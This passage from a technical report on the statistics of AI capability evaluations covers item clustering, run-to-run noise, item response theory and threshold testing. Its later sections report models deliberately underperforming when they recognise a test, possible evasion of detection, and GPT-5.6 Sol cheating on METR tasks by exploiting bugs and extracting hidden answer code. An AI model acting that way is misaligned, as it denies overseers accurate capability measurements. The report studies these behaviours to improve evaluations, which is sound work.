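The textbook formula predicts that cutting a test from 100 templates to ten will multiply the standard deviation by 2.8, but the measured ratio was 3.5. The ratio was higher because the 100-template tests used a large share of the available templates, so they varied less than tests drawn from an unlimited supply would. A finite-population correction allows for this by multiplying the between-source variance by 1 minus the share of sources used. The correction is appropriate for estimating the score on a fixed pool. The evaluator should leave it out when making a claim about all the tasks an attacker might try, because the pool is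 only a sample of those tasks.

Tasks from the same codebase are much less alike than tasks from the same template, but drawing them from only a few codebases can still reduce precision. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. Across 129 published sets of results, differences between repositories accounted for a median of 3.4% of the variance. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories gave a standard deviation of 9.0 points, against 7.1 for 40 tasks drawn at random. Qiu used the median increase in standard deviation, 25%, to calculate that the 40 tasks were about as precise as 26 random ones. Drawing five tasks from each of eight repositories was slightly more precise than a random draw, because it covered most of the eligible repositories every time.

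### Planning from earlier results

Qiu also tested whether an evaluator could have predicted these losses. On SWE-bench, he estimated the variances from ten randomly chosen submissions and predicted the effect of each design on the other 119. For designs with two or more repositories, the typical prediction came within 3% of the median result. Using three submissions worked almost as well as using ten. Individual predictions were less accurate. For two repositories, most fell between 7% too low and 18% too high, depending on which ten submissions he used.

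His recipe has four steps:

1. Label each item with its source, after fixing the mix of subjects and difficulty levels.
2. Get item-level results from earlier systems, or run a pilot with several items from each of at least 15 sources. Keep the pilot's sources out of the evaluation.
3. Predict the standard deviation of each possible design, with finite-population corrections where they apply, and choose one that is precise enough.
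4. After the evaluation, widen the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect.

In his worked example, a team wants a standard deviation of at most 4 points from 100 GSM-Symbolic problems. The predicted standard deviation is 2.6 points with 100 templates, 3.9 with 50, 6.4 with 20 and 9.1 with ten, so the team needs 50. If it had only 20 templates, it would have to find more templates instead of writing more problems from each one, because going from five problems per template to ten reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%.

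Fixing the mix of subjects and difficulties first avoids mistaking differences in that mix for clustering. Qiu applied the formula to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with no known sources, by treating each combination of subject and difficulty as a source. The formula fitted well, but the apparent clustering came from chance differences in the mix between tests. Ordinary intervals worked once he held the mix constant.

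The recipe fails for pass@16, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 16 attempts. Widened intervals covered the true average score 93% to 98% of the time on GSM-Symbolic, but covered the true pass@16 only 85% of the time with 20 templates and 76% with ten. Qiu suggests that the pilot was too small, since its estimates of ρ for pass@16 ranged from 0 to 0.61. He advises evaluators to label such intervals uncalibrated. This is a serious limitation for dangerous-capability tests because attackers can often retry.

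Qiu also did not show that a ρ measured on one model holds for another. On SWE-bench, ρ varied from about 0.007 to 0.073 between submissions, so a plan based on earlier models is only a starting point for testing a new one.

### Splitting the variance with a mixed model

Keller and colleagues estimate the sources of variation together, using a statistical method called a generalized linear mixed model. A simple version for pass-or-fail items is:

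ln( p_ij / (1 − p_ij) ) = a_j − d_i

Here p_ij is the chance that AI model j passes item i, a_j is the model's ability and d_i is the item's difficulty. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of passing, which keeps every predicted chance between 0 and 1. The method is called "mixed" because it estimates a separate ability for each AI model but treats the difficulties as random draws from a distribution, usually a bell curve. The width of that distribution describes the variation between items, and p_ij determines how much results vary between runs of the same item. An evaluator can add a term for each template or codebase to separate out the effect of items sharing a source.

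To estimate generalized accuracy, the evaluator averages the predicted chance of success over the distribution of difficulties, including those of items nobody has written. The distribution's width is in log-odds, so the evaluator has to convert it to success rates before using it in the variance formula above.

The method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did when applied to results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks. It needs more assumptions to do this, and NIST claims the advantage only when the statistical model is well specified. One assumption is that item difficulty follows a bell curve, which an evaluator could hardly check with 20 items. The method suits larger batteries, or batteries with results from many models.

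On GPQA-Diamond, the set of hard science questions, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers had assigned. A designer who wants new items to match the old ones in difficulty should therefore rely more on model results than on experts' ratings.

### Run-to-run noise in tests of agents

An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps, and small differences early in a run can change the result. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They used two kinds of agent software and two temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words), and repeated every combination ten times, for 60,000 runs in all. Across the ten repeats of each combination, the overall score had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8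 points, and the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the noise, partly because the hardware and software running a model introduce small numerical differences. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the agent wrote the same first 93 tokens, then searched a single file in one run and a whole directory in the other. Only the run that searched the directory solved the task. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to gain precision, because it changes the model's behaviour and can turn run-to-run noise into larger differences between items, which repeating the runs can't reduce.

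Four other projects repeated identical evaluations. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can make programs run faster, *AgentLens* (2026) assesses coding agents, and *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) assesses agents that use tools and images. *AgentSWE* (2026) re-evaluated a starter agent on each of five existing benchmarks.

| Test | Source | Repetitions | Standard deviation in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
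| SWE-bench Verified | Bjarnason and colleagues | 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 |
| Accelerate Bench | *Accelerate Bench* | 3 | 0.6 to 3.9 |
| AgentLens | *AgentLens* | 5 | 0.9 |
| MM-ToolSandBox | *MM-ToolSandBox* | 3 | 0.7 and 1.2 |
| τ³ | *AgentSWE* | 5 | 4.5 |
| OSWorld | *AgentSWE* | 5 | 7.8 |
| BrowseComp | *AgentSWE* | 4 | 10.4 |
| TerminalBench | *AgentSWE* | 5 | 14.5 |
| PinchBench | *AgentSWE* | 5 | 20.8 |

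The average of n independent pass-or-fail results can't have a standard deviation above 50/√n points. If PinchBench were scored that way, a standard deviation of 20.8 points would suggest that it has about six tasks or fewer, or that faults made many tasks fail in the same evaluation.

An agent's overall score can stay steady across runs even when its results on individual items vary. In *Accelerate Bench*, the same agent's result on the same task varied by 7 to 13 points on average, but much of this variation cancelled out across tasks. In *AgentLens*, the agent passed 15 of 32 test points in all five runs, failed one in all five, and had mixed results on the other 16.

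Most of these standard deviations are rough estimates. With three repetitions, the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from about half to six times the estimate. Wang recommends calculating the noise from item-level results instead of the spread of overall scores. In his simulated example, with 100 items run five times, this reduced the variance of the noise estimate by a factor of about 500.

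Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an evaluator needs to run the whole benchmark about nine times per agent to detect a 2-point improvement with 80% power, and 36 times to detect a 1-point improvement. These numbers apply only to comparisons on the same 500 tasks. One of their agents, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between evaluations. The standard error of one evaluation is about 2.1 points when it includes uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Wang criticises the confidence intervals published for Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, because they account only for run-to-run noise.

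Repeated runs also show how consistently a model solves each task, which an average score leaves out. DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. An evaluator who ran each task once could not have estimated either figure.

### Noise from the test set-up

Repeating a test on the same computers does not show how much the score depends on those computers. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings that differed only in the computing resources available to the agent. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting, which shut down a task as soon as it exceeded its recommended memory.

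Two effects produced this gap. Raising the limit to three times the recommended level cut infrastructure failures from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the score did not change by more than chance would explain, because most of the runs that avoided these failures would have failed the task anyway. Beyond that level, the score rose by almost 4 points while failures fell by only 1.6 points. The agent could use approaches that needed more memory, such as installing large software packages, so the test was measuring something slightly different. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

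Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each task a set level of resources and stopping it at a higher level, with the two levels close enough that scores differ by no more than noise. Terminal-Bench used this method to recalibrate its time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends planning for such differences with a small pilot that varies the prompts and other conditions likely to change in practice. From the results, the evaluator estimates the variance from each source and predicts the total for any planned number of items, prompts and repetitions.

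Suppose that, in the earlier illustration, the score also varies among equally reasonable set-ups, with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 250 items and one set-up, the total standard error is 4.3 points. Using 1,000 items reduces it to 3.4. Dividing the original 250 items at random among four set-ups also reduces it to 3.4, with a quarter as many runs. This assumes that a change of set-up affects all items alike and that the evaluator wants the average over set-ups. An evaluator trying to find the most a model can do needs to search for the best set-up first, then measure the score with it.

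## Getting the same precision from fewer items

An evaluator learns little from an item that a model was almost certain to pass or fail, but the calculations so far treat all items as equally informative. Evaluators can use item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, to estimate how much they would learn from each item about a model of a given ability. They can then build short tests from the most informative items.

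### How much one item reveals

The two-parameter item response model resembles the mixed model that Keller and colleagues used, but it gives each item a discrimination as well as a difficulty. The chance that a model passes an item is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes half the time. The discrimination sets how fast the chance of passing rises with ability. A model one unit above the item's difficulty passes 73% of the time if a is 1, and 88% if a is 2. By convention, abilities have an average of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1 among the models used to fit the formula.

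To fit it, an evaluator runs many models on every item, and software finds the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best explain the passes and failures. The difficulties and discriminations then stay fixed. A new model's estimated ability is the θ at which its expected number of passes equals its actual number, with each item weighted by its discrimination in both counts. The expected number depends on how hard the items were, so evaluators can compare models that took different items.

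Fisher information measures how precisely the result on an item locates a model's ability. It is the squared slope of the curve of P against θ, divided by P(1 − P), the variance of one pass-or-fail result. The slope is aP(1 − P), so the information is:

I = a² × P(1 − P)

Information from independent items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate follows from the total:

SE = 1 / √(I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ)

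Suppose ten items have a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty equal to the model's ability. Each gives 4 × 0.25 = 1 unit of information, so the standard error is 1/√10, or 0.32. The table shows how many equally discriminating items would give the same precision if they were too easy or too hard.

| Distance from the model's ability | Chance of the likelier result | Information per item | Items needed |
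| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.79 | 13 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.42 | 24 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.07 | 142 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.01 | 1,014 |

High discrimination helps only when a model's ability is close to the item's difficulty. Two units away, an item with a discrimination of 1 gives 0.10 units of information, more than an item with a discrimination of 2. A designer who doesn't know roughly how able a model is therefore needs items of varied difficulty.

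Guessing reduces the information further. A three-parameter version of the formula accounts for this by adding a minimum chance of passing. If that minimum is 25%, as on a four-option question, an item at the model's level gives 0.6 units of information instead of 1. An item two units of difficulty above the model's level gives less than 0.004 instead of 0.07, because nearly all the passes are guesses.

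### Fixed and adaptive short tests

A fixed short test gives every model the same selected items. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, build one as follows:

1. Run many earlier models on the full test, and set some of them aside.
2. Fit the item response model to the results of the others.
3. Starting with no items, repeatedly add the item that most reduces the sum of the standard errors of those models' abilities.
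4. Check how well the chosen items reproduce the full-test results of the models set aside.
5. Give the same items to each new model.

One variant takes items in turn from four bands of difficulty, which stops the test from concentrating on one level.

An adaptive test chooses the items for each model while the test is running. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, use this procedure, after fitting the item values:

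1. Assume that the model has average ability, and give it the item whose difficulty is closest to that.
2. Update the ability estimate from the result.
3. Calculate how much information each remaining item would give at the new estimate, and pick one of the top five at random, so that the test doesn't rely too heavily on a few items.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the standard error falls below a target, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500.

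In an invented example, every item has a discrimination of 2, and the evaluator starts by assuming abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the model passes an item of difficulty 0, its estimated ability rises from 0 to 0.52. The model then gets an item of difficulty 0.52, and if it fails, the estimate falls to 0.17. The standard error falls from 1 to 0.75 after the first item and to 0.59 after the second.

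Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, also tried ending the test once it reached a target precision, which they set at the average gap in ability between neighbouring models on a public ranking. The same model needed about 20 items early in its training and more than 80 midway through. Their method also avoided faulty items, which tend to have low discrimination. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set of the same size.

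### How much of the saving comes from choosing the items

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted the two-parameter model to results from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. They repeatedly set aside a quarter of the models and predicted those models' full scores from short tests. They found that about ten adaptive items were enough to closely recover the ranking on three of the benchmarks, and they put the saving at 97% to 99% of the cost.

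Most of that saving comes from accepting a less precise score, so a random subset of items would achieve most of it too. On those three benchmarks, the error with ten adaptively chosen items was 18% to 34% lower than with ten random ones. If error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, about 15 to 23 random items would match the ten adaptive ones and still save 92% to 99%. This rule may understate the benefit of choosing items adaptively. For a combined score on all eight benchmarks, it predicts that 25 adaptive items would match 41 random ones, but the measured figure was about 55.

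The advantage of adaptive testing shrinks as the test grows. With 25 items, adaptive tests had only 4% to 21% less error than random subsets on the three benchmarks. By 50 items, random subsets matched or beat adaptive ones on five of the eight benchmarks. Spagliardi and colleagues saw a similar convergence on AIR-Bench 2024, a set of 5,694 harmful requests. They suggest this happens because the benchmark has few highly discriminating items, which the adaptive test soon uses up, while a larger random subset includes more of them by chance. A random subset's score also approaches the full score as the subset grows, even if the item response model fits badly.

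Results from Li and colleagues fit this pattern. They report that adaptive testing needs up to 90% fewer items than the full test. But 100 random items predicted plain accuracy about as well as their adaptive tests did:

| Test | Adaptive items | Average error | Average error with 100 random items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WinoGrande (commonsense reasoning) | 70 | 4.8 points | 4.9 points |
| TruthfulQA (factual accuracy) | 48 | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
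| HellaSwag (everyday inference) | 41 | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |

Adaptive testing roughly halves the number of items needed compared with a random subset. That is still valuable if each item takes hours of expert time or an expensive agent run. However, Spagliardi and colleagues tested only items that a model answers in one step, so their results may not apply to long agent tasks.

Fitted item values can also reveal a model that is hiding its normal behaviour, because they show which patterns of results are improbable, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, their check for improbable patterns flagged at least 90% of runs in which the models changed their behaviour on only some items, but only 35% of runs in which they changed it throughout.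 Comparing each model with its own earlier ability estimate raised detection to at least 94%, but a newly trained model has no earlier estimate.

### The results on hazardous biology

The eight benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used test whether models refuse harmful requests, refuse harmless ones by mistake, handle sensitive health questions safely or give truthful answers. None of them measures a dangerous capability. Spagliardi and colleagues included a benchmark that comes closer, WMDP-Bio, which has 1,273 multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon. They ran 29 models on it and split the models at random many times, each time using 19 to fit the item values and ten to test the result.

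They measured success by the rank correlation between the short test and the full one, which is 1 if both put the ten models in the same order.

| Method | 78 items | 234 items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Fixed, chosen to reduce standard errors | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| The same, balanced across four bands of difficulty | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Random | 0.86 | 0.91 |

The adaptive test reached 0.90 with 6% of the questions, but a random 6% reached 0.86. Careful selection should have had an advantage on WMDP-Bio, because its items varied more in discrimination than those of the other five benchmarks in the study. Using fewer questions also saved little money. Running all of WMDP-Bio and SafetyBench, which has 11,435 questions, on 29 models cost about $100. At the same average price per question, cutting WMDP-Bio to 78 items saves about 30 cents per model.

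On SafetyBench, random selection was clearly better than the adaptive test. It reached a rank correlation of 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive test was still at 0.82 with 3,000.

A short test can have a high rank correlation with the full test and still make the kind of mistake that matters most in a test for danger. If it put the strongest of ten models in fourth place and kept the other nine in order, the correlation would still be 0.93. Rank correlation also doesn't detect errors that all models share. When a subset is easier than the full test, every model scores too high, which could put a model on the wrong side of a cut-off even though the order may not change. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) finds that random subsets often reproduce full-test results well but give unstable results from one draw to the next. An evaluator who uses a random subset therefore has to include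 the variation from the choice of items in the confidence interval.

### Calibration and models beyond its range

Fitting the item values, called calibration, requires results from many models. Hofmann and colleagues used 102 models, and Li and colleagues used more than 3,000. Few laboratories have results from nearly that many models for a private test of weapons knowledge, and the estimates become unstable with few models. The method in *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) needs fewer models because it also uses which wrong answer each model chose, but it works only for multiple-choice tests.

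Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the instability by splitting their models into two halves and estimating each item's discrimination separately in each. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of it in the other. Adding assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%.

These losses make the stated standard error too small, because the items with the highest estimated discrimination are often those whose discrimination was overestimated by chance. For items whose difficulty matches the model's ability, information is proportional to the square of discrimination. If the true discriminations are 68% of the fitted ones, the items give 46% of the expected information and the real standard error is about 1.5 times the stated one.

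The items also have to measure a single ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that their eight benchmarks measured at least two and probably three. One of these, strictness in refusing, raised scores on some benchmarks and lowered them on another. Reversing the scores on that benchmark before averaging raised the rank correlation for 25 random items from 0.65 to 0.82, a bigger improvement than any selection method gave. A battery that covers both virology and network attacks would need a separate scale for each ability. Items that share a source also cause a problem, because the information they provide overlaps. An adaptive test could pick all three TroubleshootingBench questions about one protocol and overstate its precision.

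A new frontier model may be stronger than every model in the calibration set. Hofmann and colleagues explain that if no earlier model solved certain items, the fitted formula gives them all about the same, maximum difficulty. An adaptive test quickly moves a stronger model on to those items but can't rank them by difficulty. Many short tests leave such items out. A designer of a dangerous-capability test should instead keep them in a separate set and run them on every new model.

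Studies disagree about how much accuracy short tests lose on new models. Li and colleagues calibrated a science test on models released before May 2024 and applied it to 322 later ones. The average error in its ability estimates was 31% to 50% higher than for a random selection of models, depending on the target precision. *Zipbench* (2026), another method for shortening benchmarks, faced a harder check in one respect, because it split models by strength instead of date. Short tests built from the weaker three-quarters of a set of models predicted the scores of stronger ones with an average error of 3.2 points, compared with 3.0 when stronger models were used to predict weaker ones.

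*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports a much larger loss in a setting it calls very difficult. For models outside the calibration range, plain random sampling beat every method but one. That method corrects its predictions using randomly drawn items, and it did poorly on models inside the range.

These results may differ because the new models were not equally far from the old ones. A developer can't know how far a frontier model is from older ones before testing it, so the safer choice is a random subset drawn separately within each subject and difficulty level. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers and gives similar advice. It finds no share of items that is safe to remove from every benchmark, and recommends broader random sampling when a method's requirements are not met.

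### Choosing items for a threshold

The studies above chose items to reproduce scores or rankings. The information formula can also be used to choose items for a decision about one threshold, in three steps:

1. Convert the cut-off score to an ability, by finding the value of θ at which the fitted formula predicts that score on the full test.
2. Calculate each item's information at that ability, whatever the ability of the model under test, and take the items with the most. Keep the mix of subjects and sources fixed.
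3. Set the decision rule before running the test.

Suppose every item has a discrimination of 2. Twenty items with difficulty at the threshold give a standard error of 0.22 for a model at that level. If the items were spread evenly from three units below the threshold to three units above, the standard error would be 0.39, and the evaluator would need about 60 items to get it down to 0.22. The concentrated test measures a very strong model poorly, but the developer only needs to know that such a model is over the threshold. An adaptive test would use most of its items to estimate that model's exact ability.

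Item difficulty determines which claims the test can support. In the next table, an evaluator runs 20 items of discrimination 2 and clears a model only if its score is so low that a model at the threshold would score that low or lower at most 5% of the time.

| Difficulty of the 20 items | Chance that a model at the threshold passes each | Most passes allowed | Chance of clearing a model one unit below |
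| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 units below the threshold | 98% | 18 | 71% |
| 1 unit below | 88% | 14 | 98% |
| At the threshold | 50% | 5 | 97% |
| 1 unit above | 12% | cannot clear | 0% |
| 2 units above | 2% | cannot clear | 0% |

A test made only of very hard items can't show that a capability is absent unless it is very long. A model at the threshold would fail all 20 of the hardest items 70% of the time, and an evaluator using items that hard would need 166 failures in a row to conclude that a model is below the threshold. Hard items are better for showing that a capability is present. A model at the threshold would pass two or more of the 20 hardest only 5% of the time, so two passes are good evidence that a model is above it. To support either claim, a test needs items on both sides of the threshold.

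This approach depends on knowing which items are at the threshold, and the evaluator can learn that only from models or people whose ability is near it. The Critical level in biology has no public positive control, and without one, any error in the cut-off score carries over to the ability calculated from it. Where a positive control exists, the evaluator can run it on every candidate item and favour the ones it passes about half the time.

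Stopping early can save more items. The evaluator checks the results at planned points and ends the test once the model is clearly above or below the threshold, using limits that allow for the repeated checks. Ling and colleagues warn that such rules save many items when the answer is obvious, but may need almost the full test to separate two close models. A model close to a threshold may also need almost the full test, so a developer should budget for all of it.

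## What a longer test cannot correct

Adding items and choosing them well both reduce chance error, but they leave bias as it was. The two combine into a total error, which statisticians call the root-mean-square error:

total error = √( bias² + SE² )

Suppose a model can pass 55% of tasks of a certain kind, but weak elicitation lowers its average score to 40%, a bias of 15 points.

| Items | Standard error | Total error | 95% intervals that contain 55% |
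| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 6.9 points | 16.5 points | 42% |
| 100 | 4.9 points | 15.8 points | 14% |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 15.4 points | 1% |
| 800 | 1.7 points | 15.1 points | practically none |

Using 16 times as many items reduces the total error by only 1.4 points. The interval narrows around 40%, so its upper end moves further from the true value of 55%. Keeping the 50 items and improving the elicitation until the bias was 5 points would give a total error of 8.7 points.

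For a score near 50%, chance error equals the bias when the test has 0.25/bias² items. That is about 11 items for a bias of 15 points, 100 for 5 points and 625 for 2 points. Adding items beyond that length can reduce the total error by at most 29%.

An evaluator has to estimate the bias separately, for example by running the same items again with a stronger set-up. Suppose the model passes nine of 50 items only with the stronger set-up and one only with the ordinary set-up. The difference is 16 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 28. This estimates the minimum bias, because an even stronger set-up may exist.

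METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a small development set to choose the agent software and fix spurious failures, then runs the model on a separate, larger test set (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). If METR used the test set for both steps, it might pick a set-up that happened to suit those items.

### Models that hold back

A model may also score low because it underperforms when it recognises a test. Kaur points out that if a model uses one strategy for the whole evaluation, that strategy limits how much evaluators can learn from all the trials combined.

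Suppose a capable model underperforms throughout a test with probability s, and otherwise passes each run with probability q. The chance that it fails all n runs is:

s + (1 − s)(1 − q)^n

If s is 20% and q is 10%, the model fails 20 runs in a row 30% of the time and 100 runs in a row 20% of the time. Without underperformance, it would fail all 100 about 0.003% of the time. More runs cannot bring the figure below 20%, so a test with no successes can reduce the odds that the model is capable by at most a factor of five.

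Nobody knows the value of s for current models. The blogger thezvi quotes, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. A model can recognise a test and still perform as well as it can, so these signs justify checking for underperformance but are not evidence of it.

In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) also saw the model reason about the test environment. Sol misbehaved fairly openly, which METR found reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks evaluators can't settle whether they have through ordinary pre-release testing and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

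### METR's time horizons

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is measured in human working time. For most tasks, METR estimates it by paying skilled professionals to attempt the task and taking the geometric mean of their successful times. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR runs the model six times on each task, fits a curve of success against task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

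Adding tasks made this measurement more precise. In January, METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The intervals for recent models became much narrower. On the old suite, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was more than four times the estimate.

Models soon outgrew the new suite as well. In May 2026, METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. If a model passed three of those five, the Wilson interval for its success rate would run from 23% to 88%. Adding a hundred one-hour tasks would not have helped much, because results on one-hour tasks are weak evidence of how a model does on 16-hour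 tasks.

More runs of the same tasks would not have helped much either. METR found that a GPT-5 agent always passed about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent passed half its runs on the mixed tasks, going from six runs per task to an unlimited number would cut the standard error for tasks of that length by only 4%.

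METR could fix this shortage by adding long tasks, but GPT-5.6 Sol presented a different problem. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

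| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and the interval around the estimate under METR's usual rule contains neither of the other two estimates. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that Sol is roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 on the lowest estimate. Sol is far ahead of every model METR had measured if the highest estimate is used.

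Counting cheating runs as failures underrates a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Excluding them isn't neutral either, because it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. More tasks would narrow the interval under each rule but wouldn't show which rule is right, unless the new tasks were harder to cheat on.

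METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

Errors in the human times could also bias the results. METR's analysis treats these times as exact, although some rest on few attempts and others on estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for this uncertainty, which widened the intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the times were all too long or all too short, by as much as people's times typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

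METR thinks its times are probably too long, because its testers know less about each task than a professional would about similar work in their own job. That would make the horizons too long as well. Timing more tasks the same way would repeat the error.

### When the hard tests are missing

In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) mathematically model what happens when a battery has too few hard tests. They place danger on a single scale from 0 to 10 and estimate a system's danger as the highest level that any test detects. They assume tests never give false positives, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

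The quality of testing at each level is the test sensitivity, r. It is a rate, unlike the sensitivity of a test with a cut-off, which is a percentage. If a system's true level is y, the chance that the estimate comes out no higher than some lower level x is:

P(estimate ≤ x) = exp( −∫ r(u) du ), with the integral running from x to y

This is the chance that no test between x and y detects anything. If r is constant over that range, the integral is r × (y − x).

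In one illustration by Bova and colleagues, the danger threshold is at 5 and AI systems eventually reach 10. A battery with the same modest sensitivity at every level has just under a 10% chance of missing the crossing. A sensitivity of 0.5 matches this figure, since e^(−0.5 × 5) is 8%. They then lower the sensitivity to 0.1 above level 6, as if nobody had built the harder tests, and the chance of missing the crossing rises to e^(−0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 4), or about 40%. If the threshold is in the poorly tested range, the chance is over 80%.

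The same formula shows how little extra easy tests would help. The table applies it to a system at level 10.

| Sensitivity up to level 6 | Sensitivity above level 6 | Average estimate | Chance of missing a threshold at 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5.4 | 82% |
| 2.0 | 0.1 | 6.4 | 82% |

Making the easier tests four times as sensitive raises the average estimate by one level, but it doesn't help detect whether danger has reached a threshold at level 8, because none of those tests can detect a danger above level 6.

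These numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice and that the sensitivity of real batteries is hard to infer. The assumption of no false positives matters most for a long battery, because at least one false positive becomes likely and would make the estimate too high. METR's method can also give too high an estimate, because it fits a curve to all the tasks instead of using the longest one the model completed.

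Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between hard tests and tests close to what current systems can do. They warn that evaluators who build only the hardest tests would not see a system approaching the threshold and might have too little time to prepare.

### Faulty items

On some items, correct answers are marked wrong. If a share f of the items have this fault, a model that passes a share p of the sound items scores p × (1 − f). With 10% faulty items and a cut-off of 80%, a model has to pass 89% of the sound items to reach the cut-off. Adding more items with the same fault rate doesn't lower that 89%.

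Faulty tasks matter most when a claim requires near-perfect success. If 1% of tasks are broken, even a perfect model succeeds only 99% of the time. Partly for this reason, METR does not report the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time. Estimating that length would also require many more tasks, all very short, and it is hard to measure reliably how long humans take on them.

Land and Bikel found that the most common causes of wrong answer keys in seven benchmarks were the rules that builders used to create and check items. For one benchmark, the builders paired a concise "better" answer with a detailed "worse" one into which they had inserted an error, but the detailed answer was sometimes still better. Other builders had copied errors from older datasets, and some items had no single best answer. A designer who lengthens a test using the same dataset or the same rule will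 therefore add more faulty items along with the sound ones.

To find the faulty items, Land and Bikel added a ceiling to the item response formula. The ceiling is the success rate that an extremely strong model would reach on an item. For each item, they checked whether a ceiling of 100% or zero fit the results better. When zero fits better, stronger models are more likely than weaker ones to disagree with the answer key. This method flagged 874 of about 19,000 items. Language-model judges rated 81% of the flagged items as wrong or debatable, compared with 3% of the others.

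Checking only the flagged items would miss many errors. At these rates, about 710 bad items are in the flagged set and roughly 550 are among the other 18,000 or so.

Wrong keys can also inflate a score. One reward model, a model that grades other models' answers during training, agreed with 78% of the wrong keys that Land and Bikel detected, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the benchmark items in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

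### Reliability and validity

A test with sound items and good elicitation may still measure the wrong skill. Psychologists often express validity as the correlation between test scores and the outcome of interest. Chance error in the scores weakens this correlation:

observed correlation = ceiling × √reliability

Lengthening a test can raise its correlation with the outcome only up to the correlation that a perfectly reliable test of the same skill would have. The formula assumes that the outcome is measured exactly.

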